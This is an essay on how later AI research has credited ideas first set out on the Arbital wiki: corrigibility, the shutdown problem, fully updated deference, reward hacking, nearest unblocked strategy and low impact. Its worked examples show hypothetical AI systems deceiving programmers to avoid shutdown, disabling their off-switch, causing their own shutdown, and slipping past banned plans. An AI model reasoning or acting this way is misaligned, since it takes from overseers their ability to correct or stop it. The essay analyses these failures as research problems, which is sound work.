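# How AI research has cited Arbital's alignment pages

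## Arbital's alignment pages and what a citation of one contains

Arbital was a wiki-style website where a small group of writers set out much of the vocabulary of AI alignment between about 2015 and 2017. AI alignment is the study of how to build very capable AI systems so that running them has good results. The site's most prolific alignment author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Several ideas that he and others described there appear in later research papers, under the same name or a new one, so those papers may have received credit that belonged to the wiki. Nobody appears to have published a count of citations to Arbital, so the evidence must come mainly from the papers' reference lists.

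Yudkowsky had the idea for the site, and Alexei Andreev began programming it in January 2015. Its main purpose was to explain AI safety. But the two reasoned that a site full of AI safety pages, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance, so in 2016 the team made mathematics its main topic. The site's description of itself still shows this change. Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, promised intuitive explanations for "everything", with that word struck out and "math" put after it. In a later status post, Arbital's team reported that the plan had failed because it could not find enough people who would spend the time to write good explanations of mathematics, and that its attempt to improve online debate had not worked either. The project stopped in 2017.

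The pages stayed online, but the site got steadily worse. By the time LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, got involved, nobody could log in or register, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In 2025 the forum's team worked with MIRI to import the public pages. LessWrong's announcement estimated that Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of them, mostly on alignment. The introduction to a selection of the pages, LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, also names Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as authors. The team thought that the pages had found fewer readers than they deserved, perhaps because the platform never became popular. The team was promoting the collection, but its view fits with what the founders had feared.

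### One page taken apart

According to Arbital's own guide for writers, the most important parts of a page were its title, a one-sentence teaser that the site called "clickbait", an alias, an id, the text and a type (usually "wiki"). A mirror of the site preserves the overview page of the alignment section, *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015). The page begins with its title and its address, which consists of the site's domain, the letter p and the alias "ai_alignment". The byline reads "by Eliezer Yudkowsky Mar 26 2015 updated Jan 27 2017". The teaser, a summary and the body follow. In the body, Yudkowsky defined the field and compared it to pointing a rocket in the right direction. An outline near the end is commented out in the markup, and the page ends with a reader's question about which book to start with.

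So a researcher who opened this page on the mirror would have seen who wrote it and when. The same is true of *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015), whose byline gives 8 October 2015 and an update of 19 August 2016. The mirror's index of Arbital also puts a person's name beside nearly every title: Yudkowsky's beside most of the alignment pages, Christiano's beside posts on AI control, and Soares's mostly beside mathematics. The mirror can't show whether the live site laid this out the same way, but the names and dates came from the site itself. A scraped copy of its data has fields for a page's creator, its last editor and the time of each edit to the second, and Arbital's page editor had a tab marked "History". So the pages were not anonymous in a way that would justify leaving the author out of a reference.

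The byline leaves out part of a page's record. The stored data for the page *Arbital* list eight contributors, including Yudkowsky and Soares, but the mirror's index credits only Andreev, so anyone citing the page has to choose whom to name as its author. Five of the eight saved twelve edits between April and August 2016. Each edit has a number, a time and a user name, and occasionally a reason, as when Eric Bruylant noted that he had "reworded, explaining briefly why being a closed platform is bad". Another user was still proposing changes in September 2019, two years after the project had ended.

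Dates are more misleading than names. Andreev created the page on 30 March 2015, but its promise of mathematics reflects a decision the team made about a year later. A sentence on an Arbital page is only as old as the edit that introduced it. In *AI alignment*, for instance, Yudkowsky writes that the field has no good introductory article or survey paper at present, and judging by the byline, he could have written that at any point in a 22-month span. A creation date also doesn't show when outsiders could first read a page, since the team didn't open even a private beta, for MIRI, until the end of 2015. Some pages were also copies of older writing. Soares's collection "Nate's ruminations" mirrored posts from a blog, so the relevant dates for those pages are the ones on the blog.

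An address printed in a paper can go out of date if it uses the page's alias, which authors could change at any time. The page's id, a short code such as "16x", was permanent. When somebody saved a page, Arbital converted every alias in its links to the matching id, so renaming one page did not break links from the others, but it could not do this for addresses in published papers. A careful citation would therefore have used the id, even though readers can't tell the page's subject from it.

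LessWrong's imported copies have yet another form of byline. The byline of *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) consists of the user names alexei and Eric B, listed as editors, and the date of the last update. A reference copied from LessWrong will therefore differ from one copied from the mirror.

### The ideas whose credit is in question

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its developers. The LessWrong team describes a corrigible system as one that lets you do something about it once you tell it that you gave it the wrong values. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) presented the idea in a paper, *Corrigibility*, at a workshop of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky was one of the paper's four authors. The idea therefore had a citable paper in the same year as the earliest Arbital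 pages.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designer did not intend. A system trained to produce smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might make vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces. The researcher Victoria Krakovna collected cases under this name in a post from 3 April 2018, according to LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* topic page.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code. Under such a rule, the number of lines soon becomes an even worse measure of useful work. Yudkowsky combined the law with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated, and called the combination *Goodhart's curse*.

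*Overoptimization* is the failure of optimizing a proxy so far that performance on the real goal falls. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define it slightly more broadly, as using a metric that can improve a system so heavily that further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Training is a search for a model that scores well, and the model it finds may run its own search, towards a goal that may differ from the training goal. The term dates from 2019, but Arbital already had the term "optimization daemon" for an optimizer that arises inside the product of another optimization process, a description that would also cover cases outside machine learning.

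### Four ways to use a page

A paper can cite an Arbital page with a *formal reference*, an entry in its reference list. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave a model of a complete entry when it listed the workshop paper on corrigibility on its publications page with four authors, a year, a title, a venue and a link. A reference to an Arbital page can include the same kinds of details, though its only venue is the site itself. Because the text could change, a good entry would also give the date of access.

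A paper can cite an Arbital page with a *bare link*, in a footnote or under a few words of the text, without naming the page's author or title. Readers can follow the link for as long as the address works. A citation index that counts entries in reference lists will miss it, and the page's writer gets no credit that a hiring committee would notice.

A *named mention* identifies the page or its author in the running text without an entry in the reference list. A clear example from outside the research literature is Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about an Arbital page on a proposed way of keeping AI systems under human control. The post opens by naming the page and linking to it, which is generous publicity, but it credits the page to an institution. It presents the page as a response by MIRI, which it describes as Yudkowsky's organization,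 to a rival group at the University of California, Berkeley.

The last kind is *use with no mention*, where a work uses a page's idea without mentioning the page. This is the hardest to establish, since two people can arrive at the same idea separately and a resemblance proves little. A coined name is better evidence. "Goodhart's curse" is Yudkowsky's own term, so when Gordon Seidoh Worley put it in the title of a 2019 LessWrong post, the title alone made the origin plain. A paper about machines that resist being switched off has no such distinctive term to show where its idea came from.

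Authors may add or drop references between versions of a preprint. Manheim and Garrabrant, for example, first posted their paper in March 2018 and had reached a fourth version by February 2019. "Not cited" therefore means that someone has read the whole reference list of a particular version and did not find the page.

### The test, worked through on one invented reference

Every case has to face the same four questions:

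1. Did the page exist before the paper that people cite in its place?
2. Is the idea older than both?
3. Does the reference give the right author, date and address?
4. Does the page support the claim?

Questions 1 and 2 are about priority, meaning who set out an idea first. Questions 3 and 4 are about the accuracy of the citation. How accurately a paper cites a page doesn't show whether that page was first.

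Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines two older ideas from economics and decision analysis. The page acknowledges those sources and attributes only the combination to Yudkowsky. A paper on Goodhart's law can therefore omit Arbital without denying anyone credit for the law.

Both that page and Manheim and Garrabrant's paper quote Goodhart's original sentence, but on Arbital a regularity collapses "when pressure is placed upon it", and in the paper "once pressure is placed upon it". At least one of the quotations is wrong. The error is harmless here, but a secondary page is a poor source for exact quotations.

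Question 4 takes the most reading. *Goodhart's Curse*, for example, doesn't support the claim that pushing hard on any proxy ruins the real goal, though it would be easy to cite for that. The page says the exact conditions for the curse have not "been written out in a convincing way", and it includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant in which two quantities are positively correlated and normally distributed, but only one can be observed. In that case, choosing the highest observed value is still the best way to get a high value of the hidden one.

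Suppose a 2020 paper contains the sentence "Yudkowsky's value alignment problem is the problem of developing machine intelligences that produce good outcomes", with two references. One is a 2018 survey by a fictional J. Doe. The other reads "MIRI, *AI alignment*, Arbital, 2017" and gives the correct address of the real page described above.

Yudkowsky created that page in March 2015 and last changed it in January 2017, both before Doe's survey. If Doe had published in mid-2016, the byline would not be enough to establish that the definition came first, and someone would have to check the edit history to see when it was added.

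Neither the page nor the survey was the first to describe the problem. Yudkowsky lists "Friendly AI" among the other names for the same research, and he refers newcomers to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He could claim only this wording of the problem, and perhaps the rocket analogy, as his own.

The entry gives the correct address but lists MIRI as the author, when the byline names Yudkowsky, who works there. The year is defensible as the date of the last update, but a reader who assumes the page was created that year will date it two years too late and only a year before Doe.

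The definition in the sentence matches the one on the page, but the attribution contradicts the page. Yudkowsky writes there that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, coined "value alignment problem", and that Russell meant something narrower by it, the task of aligning an AI's preferences with human preferences. The invented example therefore credits Yudkowsky with a phrase he attributes to Russell, and its reference names his employer instead of him as the author of the page.

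## Corrigibility: the 2015 workshop paper and the Arbital pages

The workshop paper on corrigibility is older than Arbital. Its authors released it on 18 October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), about three months before Andreev began programming the site. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that they proposed corrigibility in 2014. The paper is usually dated 2015 because the workshop took place that year. So no Arbital page can be the first source of anything in the paper, and any credit due to Arbital depends on what its writers added later.

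### What the paper set out

Soares and colleagues began with an agent that maximizes a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Such an agent will usually score higher if it keeps its present goal and stays switched on, so it has a reason to resist developers who want to change its goal or turn it off, even when it knows that they gave it the wrong goal. The paper cites earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky for this part of the argument.

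The 2015 paper defines a corrigible agent as one that does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers. And it preserves their ability to correct it, which means any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

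To get something they could treat mathematically, they narrowed this down to the "shutdown problem". The programmers have one utility function for normal work, *U_N*, and another that rewards shutting down, *U_S*. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets at least these requirements:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
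3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *U_N*.

The obvious approach is to use *U_N* until someone presses the button and then give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to choose. For example, say normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By deceiving them, the agent could cut that chance to 10%, but normal operation would then be worth only 9. If the reward is *c*, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so deception is worth more whenever *c* is below 7.75. The paper proves that such a threshold exists in general, and proves a matching result for rewards that are too high. In that case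 the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press the button.

Armstrong had a technique for avoiding both failures, called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. For a first action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U_N* | no press, *a*] − E[*U_S* | press, *a*].

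The agent now won't accept even a small loss merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. But it also won't accept any loss to keep the button working in the machines it builds. For example, if it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

Indifference also leaves a loophole, because the agent plans as though nobody will press the button. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It values watching the coin at 5, but values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. This gives the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown, which the third requirement rules out. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements and called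 the problem wide open.

### Where the name came from

The paper does not explain where the word "corrigible" came from. In a 2017 blog post, *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano wrote that he believed Yudkowsky had introduced the concept to AI and Robert Miles had named it. Miles, known for his videos on AI safety, proposed "Corrigible Reasoning" in May 2014 on Facebook, where Yudkowsky had asked for help with a name. Years later Yudkowsky remembered coining the word himself. He changed his mind when another forum user found the Facebook thread, and he asked people to distinguish between inventing the concept and naming it.

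Miles suggested the term, so he has a stronger claim than the wiki to credit the paper didn't give, at least for the word itself. His name doesn't appear in the paper's text or its eight references. Whether a good name deserves a reference is debatable, but it would normally earn a line of thanks, and the paper doesn't have one.

### The Arbital page restates the paper

Arbital's *Corrigibility* has no date on the mirror, but *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls it the "2015 AI alignment wiki entry". Its id, 45, also suggests 2015. Andreev created the page about the site, which has the id 3d, at the end of March 2015, and by January 2016 Arbital had reached three-character ids such as 1sm. If the site issued ids in order, as these examples suggest, the corrigibility page dates from between those two points. That would make it at least five months younger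 than the paper, and outsiders could not have read it until even later.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Forum*, an aggregator's record of the imported copy, lists Yudkowsky, "So8res" (Soares's user name) and "et al." as the authors and gives 23 March 2025 as the date of the last update. A reference based on this record would name two of the authors correctly but date the page about ten years too late.

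The page's text confirms that it came from the paper. Both discuss the same two proposals in the same order and reject them for the same reasons. The first proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it learns from people's reactions. Both give the counterexample of an agent that tries to make humans happy and considers only two hypotheses about what does this best, a certain opiate or a certain stimulant. If people object to the opiate, the agent may switch to the stimulant, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off "so that it stops drugging people" (the phrase is in both texts). The second proposal is to add penalties for deception and manipulation. Both object that the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover, and that nobody should build a system that searches for such ways.

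Arbital's writers changed the paper's definition of corrigibility. They added that a corrigible agent doesn't obscure its thought processes from its operators. They also took active help out of the main specification. Repairing a broken shutdown button is part of being corrigible in the paper, but Arbital's writers moved it to a "stronger form" because developers might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown to one that tries to be helpful about it. A researcher who writes that corrigible systems repair their own off-switches should therefore cite the paper, since the Arbital page is closer to saying that such systems merely don't interfere with them.

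An earlier version of the page was closer to the paper. It had a sentence, much like the paper's fourth condition, requiring an agent to stay corrigible as it creates subsystems and modifies itself. A later edit replaced that sentence with the passage on the stronger form.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues wrote that they would ideally like a system that understands it may be flawed, and that nobody was close to formalizing this. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* turns this into the research problem of building an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do. The agent should believe, as they do, that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything drastic without asking. It should also recognize that its own calculation that some action is extremely valuable may be wrong.

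Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude, because an agent with several candidate utility functions can average over them and go straight ahead with the action that has the best average. Telling it that the programmers know the right answer could make matters worse, since a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update on what it found, and still go ahead. The designers want the agent to doubt the formula that connects its goal to the programmers, and to leave them free to watch and correct it.

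This page's new claim is the conjecture that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core. Human values are complicated, so an AI that shared them would have to get many details right. But aliens building an AI would presumably want it to accept correction for much the same reasons as humans do, so the principle might not depend on those details. One suggestion for teaching it is to have the AI imagine that it is prone to errors and is building another AI, and ask how it would want that AI to behave.

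The page does not prove that such a core exists, and its assessment is cautious. If developers could only train the principle into a system without writing it down formally, they could not test it thoroughly. A system that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might apply the principle quite differently once it became more intelligent. Arbital therefore also recommends specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the general principle as a second line of defence. It would be fair to cite the 2015 paper for the wish behind this idea, but the name, the conjecture and the warning about testing come from the wiki.

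### Fully updated deference, with numbers

The second addition is an argument against a research programme at Berkeley, where Stuart Russell's group hoped to keep AI systems under control by making them uncertain about what people want. The idea is that an AI aware that it may be wrong about this will accept being switched off, because the person doing it knows something the AI doesn't. Arbital's page on the "problem of fully updated deference" has the teaser "Why moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch".

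A small example makes both sides clear. A machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being switched off is worth 0. If the machine acts alone, it expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Alternatively, it can defer to a human who knows the action's true value. The human lets a good action go ahead and switches the machine off before a bad one, so the machine expects

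0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better by 4. The approach is attractive because the machine doesn't need a special rule to make it obey.

However, the whole advantage comes from the human knowing something that the machine doesn't. Suppose the machine collects evidence and it keeps pointing towards the action being good. When the probability of that is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting alone is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p*. The gain from deferring is 10(1 − *p*), which shrinks to nothing:

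| Probability that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Once the machine is certain, any penalty for asking makes it stop asking. Human error makes it stop even before it is certain. If the human decides wrongly 5% of the time, deferring at a probability of 0.99 is worth only 9.4, and the machine does better by acting alone.

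The argument on Arbital goes further, since a machine that can foresee its own learning has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Suppose the machine can also disable the switch, study people until it knows the value of the action, and then decide. If the action turns out to be good, it gets 10. If the action is bad, it is still running and can do something else worth, say, 3. Its expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, which is more than the 6 it would get by deferring.

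This depends on what happens after a shutdown. One reader commented on the page that the people who switch a machine off could restart an improved version of it, so they wouldn't have to carry on unaided. If that were worth 4 in the bad case, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and the machine would defer again. The disagreement is then about whether the machine expects its successor, with people in charge, to do better than it would itself. A machine that considers itself far more capable than people has little reason to expect that.

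Making the machine believe that it can never find out what people value would not preserve its deference, because it would then have no reason to defer to them. It defers only because it thinks that people's behaviour depends on their values, and if it thinks that, it can learn about those values by watching them.

Critics have objected that a machine that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ignoring the switch. In the example, an action that really is worth +10 should go ahead. On this view the danger lies in the machine's starting assumptions. If they leave out what people actually value, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth, as with the agent that can only choose between opiates and stimulants. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't make the off-switch work. Developers want an off-switch mainly in case they got those assumptions wrong, and a machine that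 has become certain of +10 when the truth is −10 won't treat someone reaching for the switch as a reason to stop. The argument shows that uncertainty isn't enough to make a system corrigible, but leaves open whether it could be part of a safe design.

The 2015 paper already reaches that conclusion in its example of the drugs, but it doesn't explain it in terms of learning, where the machine uses people as a source of evidence until it no longer needs them. The Arbital page contains the phrase "as of 2017", so at least part of its text was written more than two years after the paper.

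### Who gets the credit

Later researchers are right to cite the paper for corrigibility, but they don't always represent it accurately. Nayebi (2026), in a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, gives a formal "Definition 1 (Corrigibility)" that he says he paraphrased from Soares and colleagues. It has five conditions, the first of which is shutting down when asked. All five are in the 2015 paper, but as minimum requirements for the shutdown problem, and Soares and colleagues wrote that they weren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Their description of corrigibility in general is the list of four. Nayebi therefore attributes the conditions correctly but treats the requirements for a toy problem as a definition of the whole idea. He couldn't have used the Arbital page as a source for this definition, because it doesn't list the five conditions.

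Other papers define the term differently. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) describes an agent that won't resist when authorized parties try to change its original goals, and constructs a "safety layer" meant to give any utility-maximizing agent this property. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) require a corrigible agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) applies the word to goals that allow changes requested through designated channels.

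All three definitions are narrower than the one in the 2015 paper, and none includes repairing a broken safety measure. In this they resemble the more passive version on Arbital, but that is weak evidence that they drew on it, since anyone who wanted a property simple enough to prove would probably drop the same condition. We also can't tell from a definition what else a paper cites, so this evidence isn't enough to count any of these four papers as omitting Arbital.

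Citing the 2015 paper doesn't deprive the wiki of credit for the basic idea, because the paper came first and both people named in the page's byline are among its authors. Citing the page instead would drop Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong from the reference, unless the byline's "et al." includes them. Yudkowsky is somewhat less visible when people write "Soares et al.", but that comes from the order of the authors' names and would have happened without Arbital.

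Two of the informal sources credit the wiki for work that first appeared in the paper. The Astral Codex Ten blogger linked to the wiki entry to show that people had worried about corrigibility for almost a decade. The paper would have been better evidence because it is older and has a fixed date. Christiano linked to the Arbital article, without comment, beside his own definition of a corrigible agent as one that helps its user to correct mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions and acquire resources. The Arbital page doesn't support a definition that broad, and in its current form it treats even help with shutdown as optional. Christiano told his readers that he was using the word in the broadest possible sense, but those who follow the link for a source will still find a different idea.

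The wiki has a real claim to credit for fully updated deference, because the explanation isn't in the 2015 paper. Blogs and forums have given it that credit. Astral Codex Ten devoted a whole post to the page, although it credited MIRI as an institution. The blogger admitted to struggling with the page "for a really long time" before summarising it with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. A critic on the Alignment Forum, trying to refute the argument, treated the Arbital page as the standard reference and worked through its example. A researcher who cited only the 2015 paper for this argument would be giving the wrong source, even though Yudkowsky co-wrote that paper.

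## Specification gaming and side effects in laboratory papers since 2016

Corrigibility had a citable paper before it had an Arbital page, but Arbital covered badly specified goals before the paper that researchers now tend to cite on them. That paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Two of them come from giving a system the wrong objective. The system may damage things that the objective doesn't mention ("side effects") or find a way to score well without doing the job ("reward hacking").

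Arbital covered much of this material under the headings edge instantiation, unforeseen maximum, nearest unblocked strategy and low impact. Yudkowsky refers to the other three in *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited on 12 March 2016. All four ideas were therefore on the wiki about three months before the paper came out in June, although the text of the other pages may have changed later.

### When the top-scoring plan isn't the intended one

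Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* analyses the mistake of asking an AI for smiles and getting microscopic smiley faces by comparing two sets of plans. The programmer thinks through a small set and finds that plan *π₁* scores best on the stated goal *U*. That plan is also good by the programmer's own standard, *V*. But the AI searches a larger set, which contains a plan *π₀* that the programmer never considered, and

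E[*U* | *π₀*] > E[*U* | *π₁*].

An AI that maximizes *U* will choose *π₀*, even if it is nearly worthless or harmful by the standard of *V*.

The page's main example is a proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that an AI's goal should be to keep getting better at compressing the data from its senses, and he expected this to lead to science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and then compress to almost nothing, which would be an enormous gain. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber missed this plan because people search for plans that they would find attractive themselves, and nobody finds this one attractive.

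An unforeseen maximum is a highest-scoring plan that the programmer didn't imagine. Edge instantiation is the claim that the AI's highest-scoring plan will usually lie at some weird extreme. In Yudkowsky's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. If its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The tiny smiley faces have a similar explanation, since an AI that maximizes the number of smiles can fit in the most by making each one as small as possible.

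Capping the score doesn't solve this. If the AI gets 1 point when the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it gains nothing from extra water, but it still can't be completely sure that the cauldron is full. If building a crowd of helpers to keep refilling it raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the expected score rises by 0.0009, and the AI builds them because the goal includes no penalty for doing so.

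Yudkowsky also considers an AI that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop passes that test too, and the AI might still choose it if any step in its search favours extreme plans for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space. He argues that the problem is important and that most simple fixes will fail, but not that it is unsolvable.

A reader asked under Arbital's page on unforeseen maxima whether the idea was distinct from edge instantiation. The two overlap a lot, and Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maxima. However, a warning can make a maximum foreseen without fixing the edge instantiation. Once somebody has told the programmer that the AI would flood the workshop, the flood is no longer unforeseen, but it is still the AI's best plan.

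Both ideas predate Arbital. Yudkowsky places them under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term, and credits Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. The smiley faces come from an earlier exchange with Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training an AI to make people smile. A paper that cited Bostrom or Russell for the general problem would be citing an older source than the wiki.

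### Banning the best plan

Forbidding a bad plan can lead an AI to choose a similar one. Suppose an AI has three plans, which score 10, 9.9 and 3 on its goal, and people would accept only the third. The programmers notice the AI preparing the first plan and add a penalty of 100 for carrying it out, which lowers its score to −90. The AI then switches to the plan that scores 9.9. The first two plans probably had similar scores because they do almost the same thing, so the second is likely to be bad for almost the same reasons.

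A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it doesn't affect the second plan. The programmers have to ban every unacceptable plan that scores above 3. If those plans scored 10, 9.9, 9.8 and so on down to 3.1, they would need 70 bans, and if they missed one, the AI would choose it.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It then moves on to cocaine, to a new drug that isn't on the banned list, to building a separate machine that gives people heroin, to paying humans to do it, and to an advertising campaign. The programmers ban each idea only after the AI thinks of it. Eventually the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it is too capable for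 anyone to edit against its will. Then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The most worrying periods are those when a ban appears to work. If the AI isn't yet clever enough to find the plan that scores 9.9, banning the first plan leads it to the acceptable one, and the programmers see the ban succeed in every test. The ban fails only later, when the AI can search more widely.

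The argument applies only if the AI searches for whatever leads to its goal, in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none works as a substitute. The goal must also be an imperfect statement of what people want. Chess is too complicated to search completely, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to keep adding patches to specify which final positions are good.

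Arbital instead recommends letting the AI use only kinds of plan that people have approved. In the example, a list containing only the third plan works immediately, but the AI scores 7 points lower on its goal and can't use any good plan that nobody thought to approve.

One commenter, evidently Christiano, thought that a system which maximizes a goal and rules out bad solutions one at a time was "totally doomed", and that reasonable people would not build it. He saw the argument as a reason to avoid such designs rather than a problem to solve within them. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that Christiano's preferred design, an agent guided by human approval, would probably end up maximizing something too, and promised to edit the article to say that the problem comes from maximizing over a rich domain where nobody can specify values exactly. The article's current list of preconditions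 makes these points, so at least part of it probably came from this exchange.

Nearest unblocked strategy has the most recognizable name of the four ideas. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, uses the name in its title and abbreviates it to "NUS". Yudkowsky's page on edge instantiation also calls it "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", so anyone looking for the idea in later papers has to search for both names.

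### Low impact

If programmers can't list every bad plan, they could try to penalize what the bad plans have in common. Arbital's page on *low impact* describes the hope that "change as little as possible" is a much simpler instruction than "avoid everything that people would consider bad", which depends on human values in all their detail. Minimizing change might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

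The table applies this to the same three plans. Suppose a good impact measure gives the first two plans a penalty of 9 each, because both disrupt a great deal, and the third a penalty of 1.

| Plan | Original score | After banning the first plan | With a good impact penalty | With a penalty of 50 on every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −90 | 1 | −40 |
| Second | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 | −40.1 |
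| Third | 3 | 3 | 2 | −47 |
| AI's choice | First | Second | Third | First |

The good penalty works even if nobody thought of the second plan in advance. The last column shows the first difficulty. If impact means the number of things an action affects, every action has the maximum impact, since even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms. The penalty is then the same for every plan and doesn't change how the AI ranks them. Worse, an AI with a crude model of the world might believe that it affects only a few things and behave well in training, but the penalty would stop restraining it once it learned more physics.

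Arbital next suggests measuring the distance between the world after the AI's plan and the world if the AI had done nothing. This creates other bad incentives. An AI that cures cancer lowers the death rate, so it might kill people to bring the rate back to what it would have been ("offsetting"). It might also try to hold everything else still, perhaps by taking control of the weather so that its later actions can't disturb it. If two AIs each stand ready to do the other's work, each could conclude that it has almost no impact, because the job would have been done without it. Arbital credits this last observation to Stuart Armstrong.

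The hardest problem is that people want some of the consequences of an AI's actions. If an AI paints all cars pink, their owners should be able to notice. But programmers can't exempt every consequence of the painting, because the paint might contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Separating the wanted consequences from the unwanted ones seems to require the knowledge of human values that the approach was meant to do without. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post on the same subject, considers an AI that gains nothing from making more than a thousand paperclips. It sets part of the problem aside by assuming that the long-term social effects of successfully deploying such systems can be ignored.

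A measure that couldn't make this distinction might still be useful. The AI could list a plan's large effects in order of size and ask its operators about them. It would then only need to recognize large effects, and people would judge whether they were good.

Arbital's page on low impact describes the work to that point as mainly some preliminary suggestions by Armstrong, most of which had not survived criticism. Armstrong should therefore get first credit for proposing low impact as a goal, while Arbital is better credited with the organized list of ways it can fail.

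### *Concrete Problems* and its relation to the wiki

Reward hacking corresponds most closely to Arbital's "unforeseen maximum" and "edge instantiation". In each case the system gets a high score in a way that its designer would reject. Krakovna's 2018 collection of specification gaming examples gave researchers cases of this failure to examine, whereas the Arbital pages mostly predict what very capable systems would do. The collection shows that the failure is common, but it can't confirm the stronger claim that simple fixes will keep failing as systems become more capable.

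Side effects correspond to Arbital's "low impact", and here even the reasoning is similar. *Concrete Problems* uses the example of a household cleaning robot that might knock over a vase in its hurry. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, cites the paper for the point that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to write a penalty for each. Arbital gives the same reason for seeking a general measure of impact. But the guide also says that to avoid side effects, an agent must understand the value of everything around it in relation to its objective, a requirement the low-impact approach is meant to avoid.

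None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" corresponds directly to Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy". The paper's argument about vases comes close, but it concerns things that designers forget to protect, while Arbital's concerns a system that gets around the protections they included.

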